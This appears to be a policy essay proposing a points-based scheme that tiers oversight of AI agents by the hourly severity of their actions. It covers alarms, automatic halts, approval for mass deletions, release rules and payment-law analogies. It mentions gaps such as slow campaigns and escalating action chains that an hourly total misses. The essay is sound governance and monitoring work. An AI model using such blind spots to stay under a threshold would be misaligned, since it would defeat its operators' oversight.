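A workable scheme would give each kind of consequential action points for the harm it could do, add up an agent's points over the past hour, and move the agent into tiers with stronger duties as the total rises. A few kinds of action would need a person's approval at any total, because a single such action can ruin a business. The designer also has to decide who counts the points, how an agent returns to a lighter tier, and who may change the thresholds. Banks in Europe already use a similar count for card payments, although Britain dropped part of it in March 2026.

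### Points for each action

A retailer would start by listing the actions its agent can take and removing those that change nothing outside the agent, such as looking up an order. Each remaining action needs a severity weight, a number that makes a more harmful or less reversible action count for more. If the agent takes n₁ actions of one kind in the past hour, each with weight w₁, n₂ of another kind, and so on, its score is:

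S = n₁ × w₁ + n₂ × w₂ + …

Recent research suggests several factors for setting the weights. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how agents handle risk, considers the amount of money involved and the number of people or systems an action touches. It also separates technical reversibility from practical reversibility. For example, a retailer might restore a deleted message from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure when a message goes to the wrong customer. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades the severity of agents' actions, considers whether an action gives somebody else lasting access. Creating a new administrator account would therefore deserve a high weight even though it moves no money.

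In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) use a similar score to price insurance for agents. They multiply the other factors by irreversibility, so reading a file scores zero however many systems depend on it. The score is only a modest guide to danger. On 5,000 runs by coding agents, it would rank a bad run above a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a model trained on the raw sequence of tool calls.

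A total also does not reflect the order of actions. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* reserves its top level for chains in which each step is more severe than the last, such as copying data out of a company and then deleting it. An operator would need a separate check for such chains.

### The refund agent's score

Suppose a small refund scores 1 point and closing a customer's account scores 20. The middle tier begins at 100 points an hour and the highest at 1,000. To keep the sums simple, the agent's messages to customers score nothing.

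| The refund agent's hour | Calculation | Points | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 × 1 | 40 | Lowest |
| Normal, with five account closures | 40 × 1 + 5 × 20 | 140 | Middle |
| Fault | 2,000 × 1 | 2,000 | Highest |

In the second case, only five of the agent's 45 actions are closures, but they account for 100 of its 140 points. Without weighting, the agent would score 45 and stay in the lowest tier.

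An irreversible mass deletion needs approval regardless of score. Assigning it 1,000 points would not help, because the points are added only once the agent has deleted the data. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) makes the same argument about any harm that is both irreversible and larger than a firm can accept. Detecting such harm afterwards is too late, so either the agent must not have permission to take the action, or the action must go through a separate system with its own authorisation.

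### What if the weights are wrong?

A weight of 20 implies that wrongly closing one account does as much harm as 20 wrong refunds, or $1,200. That is probably too high if staff can reopen the account with a click, and may be too low if the customer loses a large store credit. The weight doesn't have to be exact, because with five closures an hour the agent is in the middle tier at any closure weight from 12 to 191. At a weight of 10 it would score 90 and drop to the lowest tier.

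The refund weight has less room for error. At 0.4 points, the fault would score 800 and miss the highest tier, while at 2.5 points the agent would be in the middle tier on an ordinary day. Giving every refund the same weight regardless of size would be a bigger mistake. If a fault added two zeros to each refund, the agent would pay out $240,000 an hour at its normal rate and still score 40. Charging one point for every $60 refunded would raise the score to 4,000.

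Companies also have a reason to choose low weights. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, the head of the business line sets an agent's impact score and the chief risk officer countersigns it. Both officers work for the company that would pay for extra oversight. A regulator could publish minimum weights for common actions and let companies set higher ones.

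### Windows, totals and records

A one-hour window works well for the middle tier but is too slow for the highest. After the fault begins, the total passes 100 in just under two minutes but takes about 29 minutes to reach 1,000, by which time the retailer has lost nearly $59,000. A second window would solve this. If 100 points in five minutes also put an agent in the highest tier, the faulty agent would reach that tier in about three minutes, when the retailer had lost roughly $6,000.

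The thresholds should apply to each agent and to all of an operator's agents together. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a version of this for military agents. Each action has an irreversibility score between 0 and 1, and an agent that uses up its irreversibility budget must pause until a person authorises it to continue. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each but share a group budget of 25. If each drone used 3.2, none would reach its own limit, but the group's total of 25.6 would exceed the shared budget.

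A large total can also come from normal work. A retailer with fifty refund agents working normally would score 2,000, the same as one faulty agent, and halting all fifty would be a serious mistake. Operators should therefore be able to declare a high rate in advance and accept the duties that come with it, so that only an undeclared surge would halt an agent. An agent that starts sub-agents also needs a combined total that includes them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives responsibility for the whole chain to whoever runs the software that coordinates it, and that software is a sensible place to add up the points.

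The payment company should count the refunds, since the retailer can't edit the payment company's records. But the retailer closes accounts on its own system, and no outside company has a record of those closures. Of the 140 points in the middle case, an auditor could check 40 against independent records and would have to rely on the retailer's logs for the other 100.

### Duties in each tier, and how to leave

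| Tier | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Lowest: under 100 points an hour | Log every consequential action and check a sample each day |
| Middle: 100 to 999 points an hour | Send alarms to a person on call who can halt the agent within five minutes |
| Highest: 1,000 points an hour, or 100 in five minutes | Use software outside the agent to halt any undeclared surge, and have a person decide when to restart |
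| Any score | Get approval before an irreversible mass deletion |

None of the tiers requires a person to approve every refund, because reviewers with too many requests stop looking closely. During the fault, the person on call would receive an alarm after two minutes and might not halt the agent until the seventh minute, by which time about 230 wrong refunds would have cost nearly $14,000. The automatic halt would come about four minutes sooner, though the person would still need to work out what happened.

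An agent must not leave the highest tier just because its score has fallen. A halted agent takes no actions, so its score drops to zero within an hour, and releasing it then would restart the fault. Someone should have to find the cause and confirm the repair before the agent is released.

The score is a better basis for leaving the middle tier. For example, an agent might return to the lowest tier after 30 days without an hour above 80 points. Setting the exit below the entry threshold of 100 keeps an agent from moving back and forth between tiers, much as Regulation AT's two quiet periods would have done for trading firms. An agent that regularly closes five accounts an hour would rightly stay in the middle tier.

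### Contactless cards and the sixth payment

European payment law already uses a count since the last human check. Under strong customer authentication, banks must normally confirm a payer's identity with two kinds of evidence, such as a card and a PIN. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets them skip this check for a contactless payment of up to €50 if the customer's contactless payments since the last check either total no more than €150 or number no more than five. For online payments, the limits are €30 for one payment and either €100 in total or five payments since the last check.

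Whether a limit counts payments or adds up their value makes a large difference. Somebody who buys a €4 coffee every day would need a PIN for the sixth coffee if the limit counts payments, but only after about 37 coffees if it adds up their value. With a limit that counts payments, a thief with a stolen card could make five payments of €50 before needing the PIN.

The rule has no averaging window, so five payments in five minutes count the same as five in a month. This makes it a limit on activity between checks, like Osogami's, rather than a rate limit.

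Under the regulation, a payer can also approve several online payments together, but the approval applies only to that total and those recipients. Approval of an agent's hourly file of refunds could work the same way, so that the agent could not add a refund afterward, though a reviewer would still have to read the file.

But these checks verify who is paying without assessing whether the payment makes sense. They stop many thieves because a thief usually doesn't know the PIN, but a faulty agent with valid credentials would pass them every time. The law firm Pinsent Masons argues that the authentication rules suit payments started by people but are a poor fit for agents that make many transactions for a customer. A similar rule for agents would need somebody to review the agent's work.

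### Britain drops the contactless limits

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, first raised its limits on contactless payments and then removed them. According to RegAlert's *PS21/2*, it raised the limit on one payment from £45 to £100 and on the running total from £130 to £300. On 19 March 2026, the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) replaced these limits, and the alternative limit of five payments, with a rule that lets banks skip customer authentication for any contactless payment they identify as low risk. Small online payments still have fixed limits, which the FCA sets lower because the payer is not physically present.

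The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) explains that the change gives banks more freedom to respond to new technology, inflation and customers' habits. Of the 155 members of the public who responded, 84% opposed the plan, many because they feared more fraud. Consultation respondents are not a representative sample, but their concern was reasonable. The FCA replied that banks would probably keep their current limits for now, and UK Finance also expects this in its *Contactless cards information*. The FCA's guidance still describes limits on the number or value of payments as a clear and effective way to identify low-risk payments.

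The FCA could take this risk partly because banks generally have to reimburse customers for unauthorised payments, so a bank that sets its limits too high pays for the fraud. A retailer similarly pays for its own wrong refunds, but when it closes customers' accounts by mistake or sends their details to strangers, some of the harm falls on the customers. The case for letting operators choose their own limits is therefore stronger for refunds than for actions that mainly harm other people.

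### Who may change the thresholds?

A threshold of 100 points an hour might cover few agents today and most in three years. Payment law suggests letting a regulator set such thresholds, because it can change them faster than a legislature. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) confirms a plan to remove the authentication rules from legislation so that the FCA can write its own. It also asks how rules on authentication, consent and liability should change for payments by AI agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Buckingham Capital Consulting's *FCA regulatory priorities for payment firms 2026*.

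Zammit and Savona explain that the EU is keeping its authentication requirement but will have the European Banking Authority update the technical standards. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the reform on 29 October by 27 votes to none. The text was not yet law because the European Parliament still had to vote on it.

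A regulator shouldn't raise a threshold just because agents have become faster. An operator that takes half an hour to stop an agent issuing 100 wrong refunds an hour loses $3,000. Doubling the threshold to 200 an hour would double the loss that the lowest tier allows. But if operators had learned to stop their agents in 15 minutes, the loss at 200 an hour would still be $3,000 and the increase would be justified. The regulator would therefore need data on how long operators take to stop their agents, which they could report after each halt.

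### Four cases under three regimes

The table compares three options, assuming that the trigger counts only consequential actions: replacing compute and capability thresholds with rate thresholds, using rate thresholds alongside them, and leaving rates out of the law.

| Case | Rates replace the other thresholds | Rates alongside them | No rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast fault in a refund agent | Halted in minutes | Halted in minutes | Depends on the retailer's own alarms |
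| One request that deletes a database | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A slow hacking campaign | Missed, with no required tests of the model before release | Missed by the rate, but the developer may have had to test and protect the model | Same as with rates alongside |
| 10,000 isolated agents working on a proof | Lightest tier, however capable the model | Lightest tier for the operator, while the developer keeps its duties | The developer keeps its duties |

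All three regimes allow the deletion because none of their thresholds applies to a single act. The approval rule for mass deletions would stop it, and lawmakers could adopt that rule without counting anything else.

The slow campaign is the best reason not to replace the existing thresholds. If intruders keep to an ordinary pace, the best time to make their work harder is before release, when the developer can test the model's hacking skills and add safeguards. A law based only on rates would give up that chance. It would also ignore the model behind the mathematics project, whose abilities might matter a great deal if other people used it.

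Adding rates to the existing thresholds improves the result only for the fast fault. It does no harm in the other three cases, as long as the trigger doesn't count tool calls. So the value of a legal trigger depends on how often fast faults happen, whom they hurt, and how many operators would install an alarm without being required to.

### What would it cost?

Xu and colleagues recommend intervening when the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost. Halting the refund fault after five minutes instead of 30 saves $50,000. A dedicated round-the-clock monitor, at $263,000 a year, would probably fail that test, because the agent would need to have more than five such faults a year to justify it. If putting existing staff on call cost $20,000 a year, one fault every two and a half years would justify it.

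Small companies would find even this difficult. A shop with three employees can't always have someone ready to respond within five minutes. It could share an on-call service with other shops, or it could stay in the lowest tier by asking its payment company to reject any refunds beyond 100 an hour. The second option is cheap and safer than an alarm that nobody answers, though customers might wait longer for their money after a busy holiday.

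False alarms would be common near the threshold. Suppose an agent averages 40 refunds and one account closure an hour, which total 60 points. If these actions fall at random times, the agent would reach 100 points in about one hour in 20, or slightly more than once a day. Requiring two such hours in a row before the agent enters the middle tier would reduce false alarms to about one every two weeks. The five-minute window would still catch the refund fault.

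Activity logs also create a privacy problem. A log of a personal assistant's actions could reveal a medical appointment, a donation or a job application, even without the text of any message. A regulator could reduce this risk by collecting only hourly totals and leaving the details with the operator unless there was an audit. Staff privacy is also at risk if the log records who approved each action and when. A manager could use those records to rank reviewers by speed, which would encourage the careless approval that the oversight is meant to prevent.

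A rate trigger may do the most harm where speed protects people. Suppose malicious software is spreading through a company's network, and a defensive agent starts disconnecting 60 infected computers a minute. If each disconnection scored 5 points, the agent would reach 100 points after 20 computers, or 20 seconds, and the automatic halt would help the attacker. The company could avoid this by approving certain reversible defensive actions in advance and exempting them from the halt, while keeping the log and the alarm. The exemption would need limits, because an attacker who took over the agent could use it to disconnect the whole company. A hospital, for example, might exclude the machines that monitor patients from the exemption.

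### What companies can do now, and what needs a law

A company can adopt most of this scheme today. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, sorts actions into three groups. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifies its operator of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before high-risk or irreversible ones. A gateway enforces the tiers, so the agent can't skip them. AWS also recommends a time limit for each approval. If the limit passes, the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. The safe default for a refund is to wait, but for the defensive agent it may be to continue.

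AWS sells the tools it recommends for this, but a company could build the same tiers with other software. The tiers depend on the kind of action, not how often the agent takes it, so the retailer would have to add the points. Refunds could start in the tier that needs no notice, move to notification at 100 points an hour, and need approval to continue once they reach 1,000.

Insurers could encourage such controls before any law requires them. Xu and colleagues tested their approach on records of 1,000 real runs by coding agents, using estimated losses because there is no history of insurance claims for agents yet. Intervening according to the recorded actions reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. An insurer could offer a lower premium to a retailer that halts its agent automatically, although this would do little for people harmed by an uninsured operator.

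Some parts of a rate trigger need a law, because only a public authority could set minimum weights that apply to everyone, require operators to declare all their accounts, and check those declarations against several payment companies' records. It could also require an operator to protect strangers from its agents when leaving them unprotected would save the operator money.

Regulators could start with payments, because they already supervise the companies that keep the records. Once the FCA can write its own authentication rules, it could require payment companies to label agents' payments, total them by operator and stop surges that the operator had not declared. Extending the scheme to messages, account closures and deleted files would take longer, because regulators would first need reliable records of those actions.
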